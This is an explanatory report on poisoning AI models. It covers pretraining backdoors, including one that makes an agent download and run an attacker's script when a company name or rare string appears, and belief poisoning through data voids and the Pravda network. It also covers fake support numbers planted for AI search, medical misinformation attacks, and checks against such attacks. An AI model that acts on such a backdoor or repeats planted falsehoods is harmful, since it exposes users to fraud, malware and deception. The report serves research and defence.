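The 250-document result is open to some good objections. The backdoor taught models to write gibberish, which is a harmless and simple behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for leaking private data. Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training data, and a quality filter might well have removed pages that end in random tokens. When they tested alignment training on their language-switching backdoor, it removed most of the backdoor's effect.

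The models were also small by current standards. Olmo 3's training mix has about 23 times as many tokens as the largest run, and 250 of the poisoned documents would make up about one in 14 million of those tokens. The attack's success showed no sign of declining as the data grew from 6 to 260 billion tokens, but nobody can be sure this continues with larger datasets.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) answers some of these objections and strengthens others. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by writing commands. The backdoor made the agent write a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file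 path containing a certain company's name, which would come up naturally on that company's computers.

The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 500,000 short documents. The most effective version stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, so it had no random tokens for a filter to catch. With the company's name as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 51.9 and 13.1 per cent for the two smaller agents. The largest agent wrote the command in about half of single attempts. With the rare string as the trigger, the rates fell to 10.5 per cent of prompts in 32 attempts and 1.8 per cent of single attempts.

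Poisoned pretraining data can implant a harmful behaviour that survives at least one realistic course of post-training, and the attack worked better in larger models. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. After post-training, they never wrote the command in response to a standard set of prompts without the trigger.

However, some agents also wrote the command in up to 0.06 per cent of attempts on harmless prompts designed to resemble the ones with the rare string. If a popular agent handled a million such tasks a day, that would be as many as 600 unprovoked downloads from a strange server, and somebody would probably notice, even if the backdoor had passed every test that a laboratory had time to run.

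Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, and the results don't fit a simple reading of the 250-document finding. In all five runs with 250 documents, the finished agents never wrote the command. With 2,500 documents, the highest rate at which they wrote it was 1.4 per cent of prompts. The agents had been through post-training, and the documents were about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them had about an eighth as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250. But the 2,500 documents had slightly more tokens than Souly and colleagues' set, so a lack of tokens doesn't explain that low rate. More complex behaviour, or at least behaviour that has to survive post-training, seems to need far more poison.

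It's not clear that the number of poisoned documents alone decides the outcome for this kind of backdoor. With 50,000 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent wrote the command on 20.8 per cent of prompts after pretraining on 40 billion tokens. The 4-billion-parameter agent did so on only 0.8 per cent after pretraining on 100 billion tokens. If only the number of documents mattered, the larger agent should have written the command at least as often, because larger models were generally easier to poison in this study. But each figure comes from a single run, and otherwise identical runs of the larger agent ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent at the full 0.1 per cent poisoning rate, so the difference may be due to chance.

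For a training mix the size of Olmo 3's, an attacker would need about 500,000 of these documents if success depends on their number, and about 30 million if it depends on their share of the mix. Hu and colleagues' main experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities, because they used the same amount of clean data and the same amount of poison for every model.

Larger models may be less vulnerable to belief poisoning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text in public discussions that favoured one of two named entities, and measured how often models preferred it. With 0.1 per cent of tokens poisoned, the preference of a 65-million-parameter model rose by 18.6 percentage points before instruction tuning and 7.4 points after it, so about 40 per cent of the effect survived. In models of 709 million and 1.3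 billion parameters, less than 15 per cent of the effect survived. These models are smaller than most of the others discussed here, so the trend may not continue. But the rest of the training data also contains text about the two entities, which can counteract the planted preference, whereas it contains nothing else about a nonsense trigger.

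## The case that it depends on what else has been written

The amount of competing text may explain which false beliefs survive, as well as why backdoors survive better than false beliefs. People who hold the third view expect models to repeat falsehoods on subjects that reliable writers have barely covered, but not on subjects they have covered well. If this view is right, an attacker's choice of subject matters more than the number of pages the attacker publishes. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots that search the web, and much of it concerns a single network of pro-Kremlin websites.

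### Data voids

In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) gave that name to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Google and Bing each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of weather, property and directory pages that websites generate automatically for every town in the country. The search engines also had almost no record of what earlier searchers had wanted. Bing handled so few searches for the town in February 2018 that Golebiewski, who worked at Bing, and boyd suspected they had made them all themselves. They concluded that anyone could get a new page about the town onto the first page of results with a little search optimisation. Fewer than 3 per cent of Bing searches went beyond that first page.

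An AI search tool that fetches the ten most relevant pages has the same problem. Suppose an attacker has planted 20 pages on a subject and the tool ranks them no differently from honest ones. If 2,000 honest pages cover the subject, a planted page will turn up in only about one search in ten. If only two do, at least eight of the ten results will be planted. A better ranking could put the two honest pages first, but the other eight results would still be planted, and the honest pages may not mention the attacker's claim.

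Weighting sources by their accuracy doesn't help much here. In the earlier example, it took eight poor sites to outvote one good reference site. If the reference site has never covered the question, a single poor site with an accuracy of 0.6 is enough for the chatbot to favour the false answer, and eight that seem independent make that answer look 96 per cent certain. The void does no harm if the chatbot replies that it found nothing reliable, so the harm depends largely on how readily it does so.

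A void can also exist around a narrow claim about a famous subject. News outlets publish a great deal about President Trump, but before DuckDuckGo's AI reported that he had died of rabies, they had no reason to report that he hadn't. Counting such cases as voids makes the third view harder to test, because after any successful falsehood someone can say that nobody had contradicted that exact claim.

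Measuring voids separately from the falsehoods they are supposed to explain would help. *How to detect information voids using longitudinal data from social media* does this by comparing how much people publish about a subject with the demand for information on it. In a case study of COVID-19 vaccines, voids were associated with less credible content and more misinformation. This is only a correlation, and it concerns what people posted and published, not what chatbots answered.

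Few people search for Harrold-Oklaunion, so a false page about it can't mislead many. Breaking news is more dangerous, because many people suddenly look for something that hardly anyone has written about. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small place in Texas. Within hours, people posting on Twitter and Reddit had linked the attack to Antifa, a left-wing movement, on the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran the headline "‘Antifa’ Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media", and the search page cut it off after "Murders". Search engines give more weight to news outlets, so in this case trusting the better source spread the falsehood further.

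Golebiewski and boyd argue that someone has to fill a void with good pages, because new bad pages can easily replace any that are removed. This can work, but attackers can switch to another phrase. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalisation began when he searched for "black on white crime", a phrase that few people outside white supremacist circles used on websites. Reporters then covered the phrase, which made the search results more varied, and white nationalists started to promote a different one.

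### The Pravda network and LLM grooming

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy pro-Kremlin material from Russian state media, Telegram channels and other outlets, and translate it automatically into dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* gives a later count of more than 200 websites.

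The American Sunlight Project estimated the network's output by counting the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours in early 2025. It found an average of 213 per site and scaled that up to more than 3.6 million articles a year for the network. The estimate is very rough because one Serbian-language site supplied over half the articles in the sample, and the site aimed at the United States, which wasn't in the sample, published more in 48 hours than all ten put together. The real total may well be higher. But many of the articles are copies of one another, so deduplication like Olmo 3's would remove a large part of them before training.

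The organisation thinks the network publishes propaganda in bulk so that language models will absorb it, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for this. Its main evidence is that people hardly use the sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling sometimes doesn't work, but their operators have worked to make them visible to search engines. The researchers also considered two other motives, which could apply at the same time: saturating the web with pro-Russian content, and making people more likely to believe a story by showing it to them in several places. They conceded that the network is "not necessarily effective".

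They also argue that the network dates from February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. This argument is weak, because a footnote in the same report dates the network to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. There is better evidence that some propagandists aim to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow whose false stories the network has republished, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", though he didn't show that anyone had succeeded.

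The network's material also spreads beyond its own sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A chatbot that trusts Wikipedia could pick up a claim without fetching a Pravda page, and a Wikipedia editor may be tempted to use a bad source when a subject has few good ones.

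### Three audits of chatbots

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 34 per cent of 450 answers, debunked them in 48 per cent and did neither in 18 per cent. NewsGuard rates news sites and sells its data to AI companies. Its analysts tested every chatbot on 15 false claims. For each claim, they asked about it neutrally, asked for details as if it were true, and tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation.

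The report also said that 3.6 million Pravda articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". That figure is an estimate the American Sunlight Project made in 2025, and it did not concern AI outputs. NewsGuard did find 56 answers that linked to Pravda stories containing false claims.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in October 2025. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about broad claims that mainstream media had widely debunked, and five were about detailed stories that only pro-Kremlin sources had carried. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false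 claim and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site.

All 34 links to Pravda came in answers to narrow questions. None of the 96 answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, contained one. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of a data void, meaning that they had found nothing better, and not because of grooming.

The average was 8 per cent, but the links were concentrated in a few combinations of chatbot and question. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions, including whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia. Most other combinations produced no links to Pravda. Of the 34 answers that did link to it, 20 warned that the claim was unverified or came from disinformation outlets, ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and four used it to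 support the falsehood.

The void explains these links better than the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues admit that some of the false answers could be hallucinations, meaning the model made them up, but they think this is unlikely because different chatbots supported the same claims. However, the questions allowed only a yes or a no, and "yes" was the false answer, so two chatbots could easily have guessed wrong in the same way.

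A third audit came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages. He recorded whether each answer cited any source attributed to the Russian state, including broadcasters such as RT and sites tied to Russian intelligence. Eighteen per cent of the 300 answers did, but only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

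This result is awkward for a simple version of the data void argument, because plentiful coverage evidently doesn't keep state propaganda out of the sources. Journalists have covered the war in Ukraine intensively, yet even neutral questions about it brought up Russian state-attributed sources 11 per cent of the time. An answer can cite RT without repeating a falsehood, and some of these answers may have used it fairly. Maristany de las Casas suggests that voids might explain differences between topics, such as why questions about military recruitment brought up these sources far more often than questions about refugees. But he didn't measure how much reliable coverage each topic had.

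| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Wording | One third neutral, two thirds leading or malicious | Yes-or-no questions | One third neutral, two thirds biased or malicious |
| Answers supporting a false claim | 34% | 5% | Not measured |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 12% | 8% | Under 1% |

### Why the results differ

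NewsGuard found false answers nearly seven times as often as Alyukov and colleagues did, but it found links to the Pravda network only one and a half times as often, or about twice as often if we leave out the two chatbots in its test that don't cite sources. So the chatbots came across the network's pages at fairly similar rates in the two audits, and most of the difference in false answers must come from what the chatbots wrote about the claims or how the researchers scored it.

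The two studies scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. In Alyukov and colleagues' data, 20 of the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim called it unverified or described conflicting reports. Counting all 20 as misinformation would raise the rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Some cautious answers without a Pravda link might also count under NewsGuard's rule, but reaching NewsGuard's figure would take about 100 more answers.

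The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the claim was true or tried to elicit misinformation. If its neutral prompts had produced false answers 5 per cent of the time, the others would have needed to do so only 48 per cent of the time to give the overall result, which is plausible for prompts designed to mislead. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit allows a direct comparison because it used the same topics and chatbots throughout. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones and 24 per cent of answers to malicious ones.

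NewsGuard's own examples only partly fit this explanation. When its analysts asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which takes the ban for granted, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. But when they asked a neutral question, whether Azov battalion fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten said they had. These may be NewsGuard's most striking cases, but they still show that a neutral question could bring out a falsehood quite often if the claim was recent and obscure.

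Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for relying on obscure prompts, but obscurity can't explain much of why NewsGuard found a higher rate of false answers than they did. Ten of their 13 questions were also about narrow claims, and five were so narrow that nobody had publicly debunked them. If obscurity alone produced false answers, their rate should have been high too.

Some of the difference may come from which chatbots each audit tested and when. NewsGuard didn't report each chatbot's results, so the six that Alyukov and colleagues left out could have been the worst. Different versions of one chatbot could also give different results. In a small extra test, Grok-3 supported false claims in about 10 per cent of 28 answers, while Grok-2 supported none. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard had published several of the same claims along with the correct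 facts. Developers may have fixed those answers in the meantime, or the chatbots may have found the debunkings. None of the answers about Truth Social linked to Pravda in April. If NewsGuard's report helped to fill the void, that would support the third view, but neither audit can confirm that it did.

Language and location made little difference in the audits that tested them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, compared with 9 of 60 each in French and German. Alyukov and colleagues found no significant difference between Britain and Switzerland in false answers or Pravda links. But these are all large languages with plenty of journalism. The audits didn't cover languages such as Basque and Irish, in which the Pravda network also publishes and where data voids should be more common.

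NewsGuard doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to the Harvard paper. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion piece from July 2025, complained that the company wouldn't share its prompts with journalists, which makes it hard to settle the disagreement by repeating the test. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, also blamed voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* in October 2024, on the grounds that misinformation sites are often the only news AI models can access. Lawfare treats voids and deliberate grooming as separate causes, both of which contribute.

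The two explanations seem compatible, because the void explains why a chatbot had no better page to use, and the network may explain why it found the page it did. A void only leads a chatbot to propaganda if someone has published propaganda to fill it. A network that republishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at any of them. So even if Alyukov and colleagues are right that the Pravda network can't be targeting voids, because it republishes everything instead of concentrating on niche subjects, it could still be filling them.

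The chance that a leading chatbot would repeat one of these stories in answer to a neutral question in spring 2025 was probably closer to 5 per cent than to a third. It would have been considerably higher for someone who already believed the story and asked for more details. Both audits asked only about claims that the researchers already knew to be false, so neither figure measures how often chatbots repeat Russian disinformation in ordinary use.

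### Search results or model weights

The American Sunlight Project warned mainly about training data, but most of the evidence from chatbots seems to be about search. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot supported the story about the burned effigy with a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. The audit came out two weeks later. A developer could hardly have trained a model on that article and released it in that time, so the chatbot must have found the article through a search. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, now defines LLM grooming as publishing content so that it becomes part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", which covers search as well.

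For older claims, such as the one about US bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine, the audits can't show whether a chatbot's answer came from its training or from a search. A link suggests a search, but the chatbot may have drafted the answer from what it learned in training and then looked for pages to cite. An answer without a link could have come from either. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as it would for an ordinary user, so they don't know which answers involved a search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl, so models could have trained on them, but that audit examined training data, and the figures for chatbot answers still date from 2025. Researchers could test whether the falsehoods are in the weights by asking the same questions with search switched off and comparing models trained before and after each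 claim first appeared.

It's also unclear how many of the false answers the network caused. Pravda sites copy their stories from elsewhere, and NewsGuard points out that a chatbot that blocked all of them could still find the same claims at the original source. Some chatbots may also agree with a false claim they have never come across because the question suggests it. None of the three audits measured how often this happens. A researcher could invent claims in the same style, check that nobody has published them, and count how often chatbots confirm them. If the rate were 4 per cent, most of the 5 per cent that Alyukov and colleagues found would be errors that chatbots would make without the network.

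Maristany de las Casas says that outsiders have too little access to data to tell whether large-scale grooming is happening. On a small scale, anyone can test the search route by planting a harmless falsehood and asking about it before and after, as a BBC journalist did with a made-up story about eating hot dogs. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the answer could only have come from the planted page.

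## Do users and testers notice poisoned answers?

The BBC journalist knew that the answers about hot dogs were false because he had made the story up. Most users ask about things they don't already know, so they can't easily spot a planted falsehood. Testers usually know the right answer, but they can ask only a tiny fraction of the questions that users will.

### From a bad answer to a report

A user's report can lead to a correction only if someone asks a question that produces the poisoned answer, doubts the answer, checks it, and tells someone who can fix it. People drop out at every step. With a backdoor, even the first step rarely happens, because ordinary users don't type the trigger.

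As an invented example, suppose an AI search tool answers a billion queries a day and poisoning affects one in 10 million, which makes 100 poisoned answers a day. If users recognise 2 per cent of these as false, and report 1 per cent of the ones they recognise, the developer gets one report every 50 days, or one for every 5,000 poisoned answers.

If the same tool makes an absurd error on one query in 10,000, the error appears 100,000 times a day. If users recognise it half the time and are just as likely to report the errors they recognise, the developer gets 500 reports a day, 25,000 times as many as for the poison. Most of the gap comes from the poison's rarity, not its plausibility. Even if users also recognised half of the poisoned answers, the developer would get only one report every two days.

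The developer would also have to pick that report out from the mistaken ones. If users wrongly complain about one correct answer in a million, the developer would get about 1,000 mistaken complaints a day, or 50,000 for every genuine report of the poison. A developer who only investigates clusters of similar complaints would catch the absurd error but probably never investigate the poison.

The example is too pessimistic in treating all users alike. The 100 people who get the poisoned answer might include a specialist who sees at once that it's wrong, or a journalist who can report the error, and either can do more to get it corrected than hundreds of anonymous complaints.

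### Glue on pizza

The best-known absurd error came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In May 2024, soon after their US launch, someone searched for how to stop cheese sliding off pizza and got advice to mix glue into the sauce. A Reddit user had posted the advice as a joke about eleven years earlier, so nobody had planted it for an AI to find. Screenshots spread on social media within days, and Google acknowledged the problem and announced changes before the end of the month.

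People could tell the answer was wrong without looking anything up, and they shared it because it was funny. The episode shows that public ridicule can get an error corrected quickly. But it is weak evidence about belief poisoning, because an attacker can choose a falsehood that is neither obvious nor funny enough to share, such as a slightly wrong oven temperature.

### How often people check

When a poisoned answer seems plausible, readers have to check it against something else, most obviously the sources it cites. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58 per cent of them ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, but they clicked on a source in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to such pages. The study covered 68,879 searches, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google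 users*, and recorded people's behaviour directly rather than relying on their own accounts of it.

Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* describes a user study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk in which 19 per cent of people searching on a phone and 7.4 per cent of those on a desktop computer clicked on a citation. These figures are higher than Pew's, but they count people while Pew's counts page visits, so the two studies may not disagree. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of clicking on each summary has an 18 per cent chance of clicking at least once in 20 summaries. The user study also found a median scroll depth of 30 per cent, so a warning near the end of a summary would reach less than half of its readers.

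*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK survey by Ipsos for a publishers' trade body, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. They may do so only occasionally. The trade body has a reason to highlight a low figure, because publishers lose money when readers don't click, but one in four is still far higher than Pew's figure.

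The highest figure comes from a study of 52 people in the United States and Canada who used Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search, to look for local services. Stan Ventures' *Study Finds Users Still Visit Websites After AI Search* reports that they clicked through to a website in 69 per cent of 141 sessions, mostly when they needed to book an appointment or choose a business. Someone who visits a website for these reasons might discover that a business has closed, but people have no similar reason to open a source about the side effects of a vaccine.

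People can also check an answer without clicking its links, such as by running a separate search. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of people who had started using a chatbot. For about 20 weeks they searched the web as much as before, and then their searches fell by 21.7 per cent. The researchers think the users spent those weeks learning which questions the chatbot handled well and then stopped double-checking its answers. This is plausible, but searches would also fall if people began taking new questions to the chatbot first.

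A chatbot's general accuracy may help an attacker. Users come to trust a chatbot because it answers thousands of ordinary questions correctly, and they extend that trust to the few subjects on which someone has poisoned it. A developer who improves the chatbot's general accuracy could therefore make the remaining poison harder for users to notice.

None of these studies measured how many people recognised a false answer. A person can click on a source and still believe the falsehood, or reject it without clicking on anything. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* says 92 per cent of users accept AI answers without verifying them, but it doesn't name the studies behind this figure, so the figure is weak evidence.

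### Fake support numbers

Globes was reporting on a scam that three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, made public in September 2026. In the campaign, called Dark Sourcery, scammers plant false customer-service numbers on the web so that chatbots and AI search tools will give them to users. The researchers' detection system found attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* ("Ask ChatGPT for help and it may send you to scammers") reports that the researchers also phoned some of the numbers. The people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and could then ask for card details.

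Calling a fake support number may not expose it, because the scammer answers and confirms that the number is right. Alex Rivlin, who wanted a shuttle for his Royal Caribbean cruise, called a number from a Google AI summary and reached someone who seemed professional. According to Gizbot's *Scammers Are Gaming Google's AI Overviews With Fake Support Numbers*, he became suspicious only after that person had asked for his card details and begun adding "extra fees". He later said he couldn't believe he had fallen for it, according to TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*.

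Marcia Hannon, who was rebooking flights, also found out through a payment. The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reports that the number on her Swiss International Air Lines tickets was disconnected and the airline's online chat had a long queue, so she called a number she found on Google. She signed an authorisation form with the airline's logo, and was then notified of a $4,500 charge from a company she didn't know. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious, but its fraud checks can't correct a search result. Hannon hadn't noted which website the number came from, and remembered only that Google had presented it as the airline's. It may have come from an ordinary search result rather than an AI answer.

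Existing protections against phone fraud may not help either. Since August 2026, Sweden has required phone companies to block scam calls that use hijacked numbers, but Dagens PS's *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer* (2026) ("Google's AI answers serve up scam numbers") points out that this doesn't stop a call that the victim makes.

### How well supported is Dark Sourcery?

Security researchers benefit when people take a new threat seriously, so independent confirmation matters. The reporter at The Points Guy ran dozens of travel queries and found scam phone numbers in Google's AI answers about Swiss, Royal Caribbean and Expedia. The sources for the Swiss and Royal Caribbean answers included hacked pages on the websites of a Californian university, a fertility clinic and a US government health office. According to Gizmodo, another security company, Aurascape, had reported the same kind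 of scam in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Dagens PS says that the Washington Post and Digital Trends also found false numbers in Google's AI summaries.

This is good evidence that the scam exists and that AI search tools repeat the scammers' phone numbers. It doesn't confirm the size of Dark Sourcery, or that one campaign is behind all of these cases. We also can't infer from the number of brands how many people called a scammer, and Kurir reports that nobody knows how many victims there are.

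Anyone who opened the sources would have had good reason to doubt the number. On the government site, the reporter found a PDF stuffed with keywords, which she thought any human reader would recognise as spam. But if people open sources as rarely as Pew found, hardly anyone would have seen it. Reading only the names of the sources could make a fake number more convincing. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes an AI Overview that gave fake numbers for Emirates and cited ten sources, some of which appeared to be government and university websites.

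Reporting poisoned answers to companies that could act also went badly. The Dark Sourcery researchers contacted some of the affected companies, and most replied that nobody had breached their systems, so it wasn't their responsibility. Globes reports that Google classed misleading AI answers as "out of scope" for its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next.

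Answers do vary, as OpenAI said, but that is a poor reason to close a report. Suppose a chatbot gives a scam number one time in 20. A tester who asks five times has a 77 per cent chance of never seeing it, but about 50 of every 1,000 people who ask would still get it. The developer could search for the planted pages instead of trying to reproduce one answer.

Reporting poisoned answers sometimes works. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found copies of real shops' websites in ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI removed them and pointed users to a form for reporting others, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). The developer can block a fake shop's web address. Fake shops and support numbers are also among the easier kinds of poison to discover, because victims eventually lose money. Someone who believes a planted claim about a vaccine, however, may never connect any harm with the chatbot's answer.

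### An experiment with medical misinformation

Developers can test a model before releasing it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether standard tests would catch medical misinformation. The researchers replaced a small part of The Pile, a public dataset of web pages, books and scientific papers, with false medical articles written by an AI model, then trained other models on the altered dataset.

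The team trained its own models, which were much smaller than GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, as the supplement to the paper explains. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior author works, nevertheless describes the experiment as an attack on those two models. One group of the team's models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens of text, with a poison share of 0.5 or 1 per cent. The other models had 4 billion parameters and trained on 104.7 billion tokens, some with far less poison. The researchers gave the models openings such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and people judged whether the continuations were harmful.

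The smallest dose that significantly increased harm in the larger models was 0.001 per cent of all training tokens, not just the medical ones. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's finding that this dose, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation generated for $5, increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. If this means percentage points, the poison made about one answer in 21 harmful.

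That effect is modest, but vaccines are hardly a data void. Honest text on a subject may weaken belief poisoning without cancelling it. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers the use of only one training dataset a significant limitation. The Pile also predates the more elaborate filtering that Olmo 3's developers used, and the team put its articles straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have got through a modern quality filter.

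The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests. These included 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, 4,183 from entrance exams, 500 about research abstracts, and 537 on clinical knowledge and professional medicine. Two further tests covered general language ability.

Unsurprisingly, exam scores did not reveal the smallest dose. Suppose 1 per cent of the licensing questions concern vaccines, and the poison changes 5 per cent of the answers to those. That would affect less than one question out of 1,273, or about 0.05 percentage points of the score. Chance typically moves the score on a test of this length by more than a point. Models this small also probably score not far above guessing on medical exams, so poisoning can't lower their scores much. A larger model's score might fall further, at least at the heavier doses.

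According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, which quotes the paper, larger amounts of poisoned data also made the models produce more harmful content about medical subjects that the attack hadn't targeted. This should have given testers more chances to notice, but the benchmark scores still matched those of the unpoisoned models.

A later medical review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that benchmark performance can't serve as the main signal of safety. The poisoning study supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that testing in general fails, because the people who judged the models' continuations found the extra harm. However, they knew which subjects the team had poisoned, and a developer facing a real attack wouldn't have that information.

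The team also tried some common ways of making a model's answers more reliable. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied the model with relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. The evidence is limited, however, because the test with abstracts used only nine different ones and the models hadn't learned to follow instructions. Alber and colleagues warn that the results might differ for models that had.

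### Checking answers against a reference

Because users and exam scores both miss so much poisoning, Alber and colleagues built a check that works even when nobody suspects a problem. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link two medical concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Theirs contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links, extracted by software from published medical research.

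GPT-4 breaks the model's answer into statements of the same form. A smaller program then looks for the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the link, the check treats the statement as false. It reverses this result for negative statements, so it accepts "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" because the graph doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for it.

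The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages, and 80.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were harmful. The senior author told NYU Langone that it "could provide robust protection for medical LLMs". That looks optimistic, because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement gives an overall accuracy of 78.1 per cent. Together, the three figures imply that about 71 per cent of the passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56 per cent of the harmless ones.

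In ordinary use, nearly all answers would be harmless. If one in 100 were harmful and the check performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 57 answers in every 100, and only about one in 60 of those would be harmful. A developer couldn't block that many answers. The false alarms probably come in part from gaps in the graph, since the check counts a true statement as false if the graph doesn't contain it. When the researchers tried a different medical database with fewer useful links, the share of flagged passages that were harmful fell to 72.1 per cent.

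The same idea should work better for support numbers, because a company has only a few official ones and a program can compare them exactly. Security experts in TechSpot's report on the Rivlin case point out that Google already has databases of verified business information, which it could check before the open web. Such a check could reject the scammer's number before anyone called it.

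## Does training on feedback remove poison or let more in?

Few subjects have a reference like a list of official phone numbers to check answers against, so developers also rely on people's judgements. Staff can investigate an answer that gets a thumbs-down and remove any planted page behind it from the index. Or the developer can train the next model on a large set of ratings that includes the thumbs-down, in which case probably nobody on staff reads the answer. Users report so few errors that staff have little to investigate. Training combines many ratings, so it can use even a vague thumbs-down, but it also takes in ratings from people who are mistaken or lying.

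### How ratings change a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains the models in ChatGPT. It first trains them on example answers written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

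People can't score every answer during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Raters choose between pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1+e^−(r_A−r_B)). If 70 per cent of raters prefer A, its score should be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs.

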